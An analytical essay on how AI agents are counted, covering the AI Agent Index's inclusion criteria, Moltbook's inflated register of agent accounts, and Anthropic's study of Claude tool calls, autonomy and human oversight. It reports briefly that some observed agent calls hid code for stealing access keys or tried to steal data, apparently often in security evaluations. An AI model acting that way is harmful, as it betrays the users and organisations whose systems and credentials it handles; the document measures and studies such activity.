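The AI Agent Index is a public database built by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities. The researchers look for agents themselves and check each candidate against written criteria, whereas China's register would count whatever agents companies chose to enter. The first of the index's two editions lists 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, and the second lists 30 as of 31 December 2025.

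### Criteria instead of a definition

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found the 67 systems in *The AI Agent Index* by searching the web and academic papers, looking through the leaderboards of agent benchmarks and checking existing lists of agents.

Casper and colleagues declined to define "AI agent". Researchers in fields from cybernetics to philosophy have disagreed about artificial agency for decades, and critics say the term makes software sound human, which can lead people to expect too much of it. To study who was building these systems, where people used them and how developers tested them, Casper's team needed only a rule for choosing which systems to examine. They aimed to capture systems that could have significant impacts, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

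The AI Agent Index's test for inclusion is in practice an operational definition, although Casper and colleagues don't call it a definition. They started from Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, such as underspecification and long-term planning, but set no minimum for any of them. Instead, they required a system to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could already search the web and summarise what it found. IBM WatsonX and several customer service products failed this test.

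Casper and colleagues also left out standalone language models, systems limited to a narrow task such as proposing code fixes, and open-source systems too old or too narrow to compete with newer ones. They excluded AutoGPT and other development frameworks, which are kits for building agents, unless the framework came with a qualifying agent.

The last step in the AI Agent Index's decision graph allowed the inclusion of a system that did not strictly meet the rules. The AI Agent Index reports using this step only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner. The exception is reasonable and disclosed, but someone who applied the written rules strictly would count fewer than 67 systems.

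Each entry in the index covered one named system. Different versions of a system shared an entry, and so did copies running on different models. If a vendor sold the online shop's refund agent to 500 shops, half using Claude and half using GPT-4o, the index would have listed it once.

### The four agency criteria

For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues replaced the comparison with ChatGPT-4o with four criteria, and a product had to meet all of them:

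- Autonomy: the product works with little oversight, at level L2 or higher on Feng and colleagues' scale.
- Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into subgoals. In practice, it must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself after receiving a task without step-by-step instructions.
- Environmental interaction: it can make substantial changes outside itself. In practice, it needs write access to a computer and must be able to choose its tools.
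- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks.

The shop's document assistant could meet the requirement of three tool calls, since it might search the returns policy three times before answering, but it would fail because it has no write access. The invoice workflow has write access but would also fail, because its model doesn't choose any tools. The refund agent chooses its own tools and can make three calls by looking up an order, viewing a photograph and issuing a refund. But it might fail on generality if it can only handle complaints about orders.

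Two of these criteria are inexact. One is the minimum for autonomy, which Staufer and colleagues express in two ways. They quote Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of a system that can do "the majority of tasks independently" but needs the user for critical decisions, then say this corresponds to L2, where the user and the agent plan and work together. An agent that did a third of the work while its user did the rest could be at L2 without fitting the quoted description.

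Staufer and colleagues evidently count a product as having "write access to a computer" even if it doesn't control a whole machine. Of the 13 business products in the index, 8 act by updating records in customer databases and through similar connections.

Even so, these thresholds are much easier to apply than "meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o". Two people who disagree about whether a product is an agent can check whether it makes three tool calls. Any cutoff would be arbitrary, but a reader who prefers ten calls can see which number to change.

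### Tests that have nothing to do with agency

A product that passed all four agency criteria still had to meet at least one of three criteria for impact:

- Public interest: at least 10,000 Google searches, or at least 20,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark or endorse a project.
- Market significance: a developer worth at least $1 billion.
- Developer significance: a developer that has signed certain safety commitments, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group) or appears in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

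Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, easily exceeded all three thresholds. It had up to 348,625 searches in a month and 50,700 GitHub stars, and Anthropic was valued at $183 billion.

None of these criteria measures deployment, although Staufer and colleagues say they focused on the most widely deployed agents. A little-used agent from Microsoft would pass because of Microsoft's size. Hundreds of offices could use an agent from a start-up worth $50 million, and it could still fail if few people searched for it by name. The researchers had little choice, since developers rarely publish comparable figures on use, but the index is closer to a list of prominent agents than of heavily used ones.

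Finally, every product had to meet three criteria for practicality. It had to be available to the public, usable with minimal setup and no software engineering skills, and able to do general-purpose tasks.

The requirement for general-purpose tasks excluded some very capable agents. Staufer and colleagues left out GitHub Copilot, for example, as a coding-only tool. Copilot could meet the generality criterion, which requires only versatility across related tasks, but still fail this requirement because all of its tasks involve software.

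Claude Code is also marketed for coding, but the index includes it because it can do general-purpose work through code. If a user asks it to rename 2,000 photographs by date, it can write and run a short program to do it. The index also includes two other coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

These products differ only slightly from GitHub Copilot, because any coding agent that can run commands on a computer can, in principle, do the same kind of work. Inclusion therefore depends on how far a product restricts its users to software projects. Staufer and colleagues gave a more concrete test in their instructions for finding candidates. They asked for coding agents that could take actions other than coding and that supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools.

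The requirement for public availability excluded every agent a company builds for itself. Neither the insurer Premera's 900 agents nor the shop's refund agent would count. This is a large omission, because about half the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey were for internal use. Staufer and colleagues are most concerned about agents that AI companies use internally, which they describe as much more opaque than the products in the index.

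A product's absence from the index can therefore mean very different things:

| Reason for exclusion | Example | Could it still be an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little agency | An assistant that only answers questions from documents | Not by the index's criteria |
| Too little impact | A small start-up's agent that few people search for | Yes |
| Not public | An insurer's agents for its own staff | Yes |
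| Needs software engineers | A kit for building agents | Not the kit, but agents built with it could be |
| Limited to one domain | GitHub Copilot | Yes |

### From 95 candidates to 30

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, which they found by querying ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in web-search modes. They compared the list with the first edition and two other lists, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. They then screened the candidates against the criteria. When a case was ambiguous, they researched the product fully before deciding.

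Obscure agents were unlikely to reach the stage where the researchers applied the impact criteria. To find candidates, they asked for the "most significant" agents, and in one question they asked the model to focus on agents that many people used, that came from notable companies or that people talked about a lot.

The paper names all 95 candidates but doesn't give individual reasons for rejecting 65 of them. Cursor, Devin, Windsurf and Replit Agent are for coding and Harvey Agents is for lawyers, so they probably failed the requirement to be general-purpose. OpenAI's Agent SDK is a kit for programmers and was probably rejected because it requires engineering skills. Without the reasons, readers can't tell how many of the 65 failed the agency requirement.

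The acceptance rate of 32% (30 out of 95) is therefore not an estimate of what share of products sold as agents are genuine. It also can't confirm or refute Gartner's figure of 130 genuine vendors, because Gartner was judging whether sellers deserved the label, while the index rejected some products that clearly deserved it. Gartner also counted vendors, while the index counted products. The 30 products it lists come from 22 developers, and five are from OpenAI.

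Staufer and colleagues listed a company's products separately if they targeted different audiences, so OpenAI has five entries. Where a company offered both ready-made agents and a tool for building similar ones, they combined them into one entry. Microsoft has a single entry, which covers Copilot Studio and any agents its customers could build there, regardless of how many they build.

### Why the total fell from 67 to 30

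The number of agents in the index fell by more than half in a year because the researchers made the criteria for inclusion stricter. Casper and colleagues had advised future work to narrow its scope, for example by setting a higher threshold for agency or expected impact, and the second edition raised both thresholds.

The new criteria exclude much of what the first edition covered. Of the original 67 systems, 50 specialised in software engineering or in operating computers, and the general-purpose rule excludes those that only write code. Another rule excludes systems that need an engineer to set them up, which would apply to many of the 18 from academic groups. These categories overlap, and some of the systems in them might still qualify, so the published figures don't show how many of the original 67 would pass.

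The researchers also chose to collect more about each product, with 45 pieces of information instead of 33. That is still less work in total:

- First edition: 67 × 33 = 2,211 fields
- Second edition: 30 × 45 = 1,350 fields

A fair measure of change would require applying one set of criteria at both dates, which neither edition does. Other evidence suggests growth. About half of the 67 systems first appeared in the second half of 2024, and developers released or made major agentic updates to 24 of the 30 products in 2024 or 2025. AIAgentsList.com, a directory with looser standards, lists more than 600 products. The release dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because any list of current products omits older ones that have closed, but nothing in either edition suggests a decline.

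The first edition of the index required a system to be more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, but the second includes ChatGPT among its 30 systems. Both the standard and the products have changed. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI added agentic features over time, which explains part of the difference.

But ChatGPT looks like a borderline case. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry rates it at L1–L2, says that users do the planning for complex tasks, and describes its actions as returning text and images to the user. This is hard to reconcile with a requirement for write access. The best argument for including ChatGPT may be that the entry mentions support for MCP, which could let it act through outside tools. The Index's *Gemini* entry gives Google's chatbot the same rating, although Gemini's built-in tools include a sealed-off environment for running code.

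### Products without a single level of autonomy

Staufer and colleagues rated every product on Feng and colleagues' scale, from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Most received a range of levels. Chat products were usually rated L1–L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next instruction.

A chat product can span the whole scale. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at L1 and "deep research", a mode in which the model investigates a question and writes a report by itself, at L3–L5. A user can switch between them with a click. The AI Agent Index rates *ChatGPT Agent*, a mode that can operate websites, at L2–L4. The user can take over at any time, which is typical of L2, but if the agent asks for feedback and gets none, it sometimes continues anyway, which the researchers classed as L4. Staufer and colleagues warn that people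 using such a product may not realise when a request will lead to actions with real consequences.

Products for businesses have one level while someone is designing an agent and another once it is running. Suppose a manager at the shop uses one of these products to build the invoice workflow. She picks the trigger, the actions and the limits herself, perhaps with suggestions from an AI assistant, so the design work is at L1 or L2. The finished workflow pays suppliers without asking anyone, which is L5. Staufer and colleagues found that agents built with these platforms often run at L3–L5. The level at which the agent runs matters far more for assessing risk, because a running agent can spend money.

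Browser agents, which click and type on web pages for the user, were at L4–L5. After sending a request to Perplexity's Comet, for example, a user can stop it but has little chance to steer it. This finding is based on only five products, and it isn't entirely clear which five, because the paper uses Browser Use as an example of a browser agent but the index's website lists it as a business product.

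Anyone counting these products by level has to choose which level to use, as with Dayos's agent for IT requests. The table shows six of the published ratings, including those from the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* and *Copilot Agents* entries.

| Product | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | L1 | L2 |
| Gemini | L1 | L2 |
| Claude Code | L1 | L4 |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2 | L4 |
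| Agents built with Copilot Studio | L2 | L4 |
| Comet | L4 | L5 |

Four of the six products are at L4 or above if classified by their highest level, but only Comet is if they are classified by their lowest. Using the midpoint of each range doesn't help, because Claude Code's would be 2.5, which describes neither the mode in which it only proposes a plan nor the one in which it works without approval.

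The index's minimum of L2 works only if it is applied to each product's highest level. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Code would all fail if judged by their lowest levels. Using the highest level is sensible for an index of what products can do, but it means that "L2 or higher" describes a product's most independent mode, which may not be how most people use it.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* for 2025 also reports that 13 of the 30 products have "frontier levels of autonomy", and that developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. It doesn't define "frontier" as a particular level. Because these ranges are so wide, the count could be noticeably higher or lower than 13 depending on whether the cut-off was L4 or L5.

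A high autonomy level also doesn't tell us whether anyone can stop the agent. Feng and colleagues' L5 includes an emergency off-switch. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. They found no documented way to pause or stop four others, including IBM's watsonx and the automation platform n8n, although these products can run by themselves.

### What the researchers could check

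Staufer and colleagues used only public information, such as product documentation, demonstration videos and company policies, along with corrections from developers. They opened accounts and tried the products where possible, but they did not run experiments. This makes it hard to check whether a product meets the criterion of making three tool calls "reliably". Documentation can show that an agent is designed to do this, but measuring reliability would mean giving the agent the same tasks many times and recording how often it succeeded.

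The lack of testing also affected the autonomy ratings. In the AI Agent Index's entry for *Comet*, the researchers say they could not tell whether the agent belonged at L4 or L5 because they had not seen it ask for approval. They might have settled the question in a few minutes by sending it to a checkout page with a full basket.

The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the draft entries, but only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about 17%. They marked these "none found" and used "none" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. This keeps readers from assuming that an agent lacks a feature because the company published nothing about it.

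The researchers checked one another's work more thoroughly. Each handled particular fields across all 30 products, so the same judgement applied to every autonomy rating. At least one colleague reviewed each entry, and the team had to resolve disagreements over 37 fields, fewer than 3% of the total. That is a good result, although a reviewer who can see the first answer is more likely to agree with it than one who starts with a blank field.

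For platforms, the researchers described the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, which is the index's most important limit for counting. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for sales and marketing, can reach L5 when a change in the data triggers an agent automatically, but by default its actions require approval. If most customers keep the default, most Breeze agents run below the level in the index. The opposite error is also possible, since a customer with skilled engineers might build something more independent than the researchers considered. The index contains no figures on how customers configure their agents, so it can't be used to determine which error is more common.

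Defaults also change after the cut-off date. At the end of 2025, Claude Code asked for permission before it edited files or ran commands, unless the user had turned on automatic approval. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that several of its plans would soon start in a mode where an automated check reviews each action instead, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on three of its plans. The index's rating of L1–L4 may still describe what a user can choose, but many people who never open the settings now get far fewer approval requests than they would have when the researchers rated the product.

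## Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents

Unlike the AI Agent Index, which counts products, a platform's register counts accounts. The best-known register of agents belongs to Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026. Its rules let people read but allowed only AI agents to post, comment and vote. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents.

### How an agent joined

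Most of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Many owners connected it to their email and other private data. An assistant like this meets most definitions of an agent because it chooses its own tools and can change things outside itself.

Willison (2026) described the sign-up process in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. An owner sent their assistant a link to a page of instructions. The assistant followed them to register an account, then sent the owner a "claim link". The owner then posted a tweet to prove that the agent was theirs. Because registration came before the claim, an account could exist without an owner.

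The instructions also told the assistant to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks that OpenClaw runs at intervals. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the assistant was to fetch the site's latest instructions and follow them. On each visit, it read what others had written and decided whether to post or comment. It could continue for weeks without a new prompt from its owner.

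When Willison wrote about the site on 30 January, its homepage listed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. Fewer than one in ten agents could therefore have written a post, although others may have commented.

### What Wiz found in the database

On 31 January, the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read its database. It listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners.

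- Average per owner: 1,500,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 88

Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could create accounts, so a simple loop could register millions. It also had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI. A person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request, and the online shop's refund script could have had an account with a few extra lines of code.

Neowin reports that one researcher said his AI agent had registered 500,000 accounts. If the total includes all of those, one person was responsible for a third of it, and everyone else averaged about 59 accounts each.

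Wiz described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but most of the accounts may not have belonged to anyone's fleet. By 6 June, Moltbook's homepage listed 2,895,874 registered agents and labelled only 206,839, or 7%, as "human-verified". If the share was similar in January, most of the 1.5 million accounts had no owner, and a typical owner had far fewer agents than the average of 88.

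### Accounts that posted

Researchers can use the site's public pages to count the accounts that have posted or commented. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 such accounts by 6 October 2026. They put this at about 12% of registered accounts, but used the old total of 1.5 million. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) counted 181,585 by 15 June, about 6% of all accounts registered as of that month.

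Lai and colleagues also found that 97% of the accounts in their data displayed the X (formerly Twitter) handle of the person who had claimed them. If "human-verified" means claimed by such a person, about 85% of verified accounts had posted or commented by June, compared with roughly 0.2% of the rest. Asking for a tweet was a weak check, but it separated used accounts from unused ones quite well.

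Counts from the first two weeks are much lower than 1.5 million. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found 34,905 accounts that had written posts by 7 February. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) found 46,872 accounts by 8 February, but this is a minimum because its data covered only about half of the site's posts. De Marzo and colleagues, who collected data for longer, found about 124,000 active accounts in the busiest week of the launch period.

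### Telling agents from their owners

An account that posts may still have a person behind each message. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to use timing to distinguish agents posting on their own from those prompted by people. It covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over the site's first 14 days. Li reasoned that an agent on a scheduled heartbeat would post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person would post at irregular ones.

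Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Two accounts that both post every four hours on average can have very different scores:

- Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours: 0.7 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.2
- Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours: 5.2 ÷ 4 = 1.3

Li classed accounts with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those with scores above 1 as human-influenced. The method needs several posts per account, so Li applied it only to the 9,838 accounts with at least five.

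| Result | Accounts | Share of those classified | Share of all 55,932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous pattern | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced pattern | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Even if Li classified these accounts correctly, the autonomous share of all 55,932 could be from about 3% to 90%, depending on the mixed and unclassified accounts.

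The classifications are also doubtful, because an agent can post irregularly without any help. Imagine one that wakes exactly every four hours and has the same chance, p, of posting each time. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is √(1 − p):

- Posts on 90% of visits: √0.1 ≈ 0.32, autonomous
- Posts on 50% of visits: √0.5 ≈ 0.71, mixed
- Posts on 10% of visits: √0.9 ≈ 0.95, mixed

The agent has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous, so a selective agent fails the test.

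One long interruption can distort the score more. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among 60 intervals, would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced. Li's results for shorter periods are consistent with this distortion. Between 7 and 10 February, after the site had returned, 39.3% of classifiable accounts showed an autonomous pattern, compared with 15.3% for the full two weeks.

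Li's main evidence that the method works comes from the same shutdown. Moltbook had reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that human-run accounts came back first. But Li also writes that agents on a heartbeat resumed before their owners returned, because they needed no manual reconfiguration. The exact start and end times that Li gives for the shutdown are 68 hours apart, so the figure of 44 hours is right only if the shutdown began a day later. Li found no relationship between timing and two other possible checks, the content of posts and the owners' X accounts. Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed on which to test the method.

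Regular timing is better evidence of automation, but not necessarily of AI. A simple script that posts the same advertisement every four hours would get a score near zero. Brach and colleagues cite earlier research that found activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were triggering many posts. But an assistant running on a laptop could produce the same pattern, because it stops when its owner closes the lid.

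*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) uses timestamps accurate to a fraction of a second and presents three agents whose "machine signatures" rule out a person operating them by hand.

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that public data alone cannot show whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own, because its owner could have privately told it what to write. They allow a partial exception for speed. An agent that responds to unexpected news faster than a person could type an instruction probably acted alone, but a slow response does not show whether it did.

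Owners direct their agents to different degrees, from telling them to "be helpful" to dictating the exact text of a post and when to publish it. Lai and colleagues found many owners in between. One had set his agent to write about food affordability, noticed that it was repeating itself and widened its subject to finance. Another said he "didn't really care too much" what his agent wrote, as long as other agents upvoted it and nobody flagged it as spam. In a survey of 53 owners, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. Owners who answer a survey about their agent are probably more involved than most, and the researchers had selected agents whose posts were unusually distinctive. Even so, sorting accounts into "autonomous" and "human-directed" doesn't work well for an agent that chooses its own words and posts on schedule while its owner adjusts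 it every week.

### Which total answers which question

| What is counted | Total | Date in 2026 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | About 1.5 million | 31 January | How many sign-ups had the site accepted? |
| Human-verified accounts | 206,839 | 6 June | How many accounts had a person vouched for? |
| Accounts that posted or commented | 184,909 | 6 October | How many accounts had ever been active? |
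| Accounts active in the busiest week | About 124,000 | Launch period | How many accounts were in use at the peak? |
| Accounts with sustained, regular activity | 30,076 | 15 June | How many accounts kept going? |
| Accounts with an autonomous posting pattern | 1,510 | 10 February | How many accounts can timing mark as probably automated? |
| Owners | About 17,000 | 31 January | How many people were behind the claimed accounts? |

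Lai and colleagues counted 30,076 accounts that were at least 15 days old and had at least ten regularly spaced posts or comments, with no more than one gap longer than a week. This is closer to a count of working agents than the register is, but it can't exclude scripts.

The 1.5 million figure is the correct count of login tokens that a security team had to replace after Moltbook's database was exposed. Every registered account had a token in the database, including accounts that had never posted, and anyone who copied a token could post as that agent. The figure is too high as an estimate of the number of agents on Moltbook, and it can't be used to estimate the number worldwide because it leaves out every agent that never joined.

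News reports often set the 17,000 owners against the 1.5 million, as if the smaller number were the true count of agents. But an owner can run several agents or none. Four invented owners show how far apart the totals can be:

| Owner | Accounts | Working agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one assistant | 1 | 1 |
| Runs four assistants with different instructions and jobs | 4 | 4 |
| Registers 100 accounts with a script and never uses them | 100 | 0 |
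| Has no assistant and posts by hand | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 106 | 5 |

The register would list 106 agents and the owner table four people, but there are five working agents. The two errors in the owner count partly cancel here, but nobody knows whether they do on Moltbook. Lai and colleagues designed their survey so that people with several agents would answer about only one. Each of the 845 agents on their contact list was linked to a different X account, which suggests that large fleets were rare among established, distinctive agents, although a person with three X accounts would still be counted as three owners.

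Sometimes several accounts should probably count as one agent. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected by early February, and had posted nearly all of theirs on a single day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four, but concedes that the unusual variety of their comments is evidence against this. If one program was posting under all four names for the same purpose, it would count as one agent under Arbel and colleagues' rule for legal liability.

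Counting comments instead of accounts would not avoid the problem. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots had flooded less than 1% of posts, but those posts held about half of the comments in the study's dataset.

### The register since January

In February, Moltbook introduced a test meant to keep people out. Before posting, an account must solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle, written in garbled text, faster than most people could read it. A person can pass by having a script send the puzzle to a language model, so passing shows that the account had access to an AI, but not that the AI wrote the post. Meta bought the site on 10 March.

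The number of registered agents kept growing, from more than 1.6 million on 5 February (Fortune, 2026) to nearly 2.9 million in June, but use of the site fell. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of accounts active each week had dropped to less than a tenth of its peak, and that only a few tens of accounts a day were posting or commenting for the first time. In early October the site was still receiving about 10,000 posts a day, from at most about 12,000 accounts active each week, less than 0.5% of the number registered in June.

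## Anthropic's measurement of tool calls and autonomy

Moltbook's register lists accounts whether or not an agent is using them. A company that runs the model behind an agent can count activity, because the agent has to send the model a request each time it needs to decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of these requests from late 2025 and early 2026. The records come from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude, and from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

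For this study, Anthropic defined an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", such as running code, calling other software and sending messages to other agents. This is looser than Anthropic's earlier definition, which requires models to direct their own processes. A program that follows a fixed script but lets the model search a database once would count as an agent only under the looser definition.

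Tool calls that only read information also count as actions, since one group in Anthropic's results retrieved and displayed patients' medical records. The online shop's document assistant would therefore count each time it searched the returns policy. The invoice workflow probably wouldn't count, because its model reads invoices without calling a tool and the shop's software makes any payments.

### Why the unit is a tool call

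Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on Claude and makes three tool calls to settle one complaint. Anthropic receives several separate requests. It can't reliably link them into a session, and it can't see how the shop built its software, so it can't tell whether the requests came from one agent or from three agents that each did one step.

A tool call avoids this problem because it appears in the model's response to a single request. Anthropic can also look at the request's context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It can therefore describe what agents do for thousands of customers without deciding where one agent ends and the next begins.

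The drawback is that Anthropic has to judge each tool call without seeing the whole sequence. Reading a customer list and sending an email are both ordinary work for an agent, but an agent that reads the list and then sends an email may be leaking it. Anthropic also cannot tell how many agents made the calls, so the study describes agents' activity but gives no total number of agents.

Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, including when the user steps in. But Claude Code is one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering.

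Outside researchers face a similar choice. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a public dataset of 28,487,431 tool calls, grouped by session, that agents made on GitHub's cloud platform between May 2025 and September 2026. Nearly all the sessions come from GitHub's own Copilot agent, so the dataset, like Claude Code's records, mostly covers one product.

### Results from 998,481 calls

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude classify them:

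- Nearly 50% were for software engineering.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

No other field came close to software. The software company Cosmic gives the next largest share as 9.1%, for back-office automation.

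The 0.8% sounds reassuring, but it is a share of calls, and one task can take many calls. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) reports on a workshop where data curators used Claude Code, and its logs contain 5,816 tool calls in 153 sessions, or about 38 each. If API agents worked in sessions of that length, 0.8% of calls would be a much larger share of sessions:

- Irreversible calls per session: 38 × 0.008 ≈ 0.3

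Up to 30% of sessions could then include an irreversible action. The true share would be lower if irreversible calls tend to come in batches, for example when an agent emails 200 customers in one session. Anthropic can't check this on its API because it can't group the calls into sessions.

Anthropic also can't distinguish real work from tests. It believes that many of the most alarming tool calls, such as attempts to steal data, came from security evaluations, and it can't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through.

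### Why busy agents weigh more

Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by call over-represents agents that make many calls. If the shop's refund agent handles 90 complaints in a day with four calls each, and its coding agent does ten jobs with 40 calls each, the coding agent makes 400 of the 760 calls but does only 10 of the 100 tasks.

| Agent | Sessions | Calls per session | Total calls | Share of sessions | Share of calls |
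|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 90 | 4 | 360 | 90% | 47% |
| Coding agent | 10 | 40 | 400 | 10% | 53% |

Software engineering would make up more than half of a random sample of the shop's tool calls, but it accounts for a tenth of the shop's agent sessions and one of its two configured agents.

The same distortion affects the figures on oversight. If a programmer supervises everything the coding agent does and nobody supervises the refund agent, 53% of calls have a human in the loop, but only 10% of sessions do. The share of sessions with a human in the loop could be lower or higher than Anthropic's 73% of calls, depending on whether people supervise the busiest agents more or less than the others.

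A related problem in Anthropic's wider research on how people use Claude is that one programmer's afternoon of work can look like many small jobs. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* quotes the company as saying that Claude Code "splits coding work into smaller API calls, which are labeled as distinct tasks".

Tool calls are a useful unit for measuring how often agents change files or send money. They also matter for risk, because an agent that acts 40 times has more chances to go wrong than one that acts four times. But calls are a poor unit for estimating how many agents exist or how many companies use them for each kind of work.

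### How Claude scored risk and autonomy

Claude also gave each call two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one means that it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group. These are some of the groups at the extremes:

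| What the calls did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hid code for stealing access keys in what looked like normal software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moved reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checked at intervals that a system was working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The routine system check gets one of the highest autonomy scores and almost the lowest risk score. An agent can run without supervision and still pose little risk, which is a good reason to measure autonomy and risk separately.

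Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score, relying instead on the model's general judgement so that it could take unexpected details into account. Anthropic advises using the scores to compare actions rather than reading any one of them literally. This limits their use in a count, because there is no obvious score at which a call becomes "autonomous". A score of 8 also does not correspond to any of Feng and colleagues' levels from L1 to L5.

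Averages also hide rare high-risk calls. If 99 calls in a group have a risk score of 2 and one has a score of 10, the group's average is 2.08. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and risky use by one company would not appear at all.

### Why human involvement is probably overstated

Anthropic's staff checked some of Claude's labels by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it was sometimes wrong when it labeled a call as having one, because a conversation can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent. For example, an agent that moderates comments on a website reads text by people who aren't supervising it.

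Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude's labelling errors mostly overstated it. Of every 1,000 calls, Claude labelled about 730 as having a human in the loop and 270 as having none. If a hypothetical 100 of the 730 labels were wrong and all 270 were right, the true share of calls with a human in the loop would be 63%. The 80% figure for safeguards has the same weakness, since human approval is one of the safeguards it includes.

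Another possible source of error is text that one model writes for another. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when a user has Claude Code start new agent sessions, the instructions can look exactly like messages a person typed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked 100 such messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, so the problem may be small so far. It would grow if more agents took instructions from other agents.

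However, the upper bound covers only what Anthropic can see. If the refund agent prepares a payment and an employee approves it later in the shop's own software, the call may look fully autonomous. Because of this possibility, which Anthropic also mentions, I would be cautious about treating 73% as a strict maximum, although the errors Anthropic found all point to a lower number.

Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having a human involved, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The average of 73% therefore depends partly on how much simple work is in the sample.

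Later work by Anthropic gives more reason to treat such labels with care. For *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study its usage data by writing questions that Claude answered about each conversation. The results were sensitive to the wording of the questions, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that when a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even with almost no evidence. The February study reduced this risk by allowing answers such as "not inferable".

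The outside teams have not tested the February results. Each received data on about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts and none from API customers.

### How long Claude Code works before stopping

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

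The length of a typical turn barely changed over those months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. A small number of very long turns grew longer, then became somewhat shorter again by mid-February.

Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because other things change it. Imagine a job that takes Claude 20 minutes with no human help:

- With a model that works 2.5 times as fast: 20 ÷ 2.5 = 8 minutes
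- With the work split evenly among four subagents running at once: 20 ÷ 4 = 5 minutes

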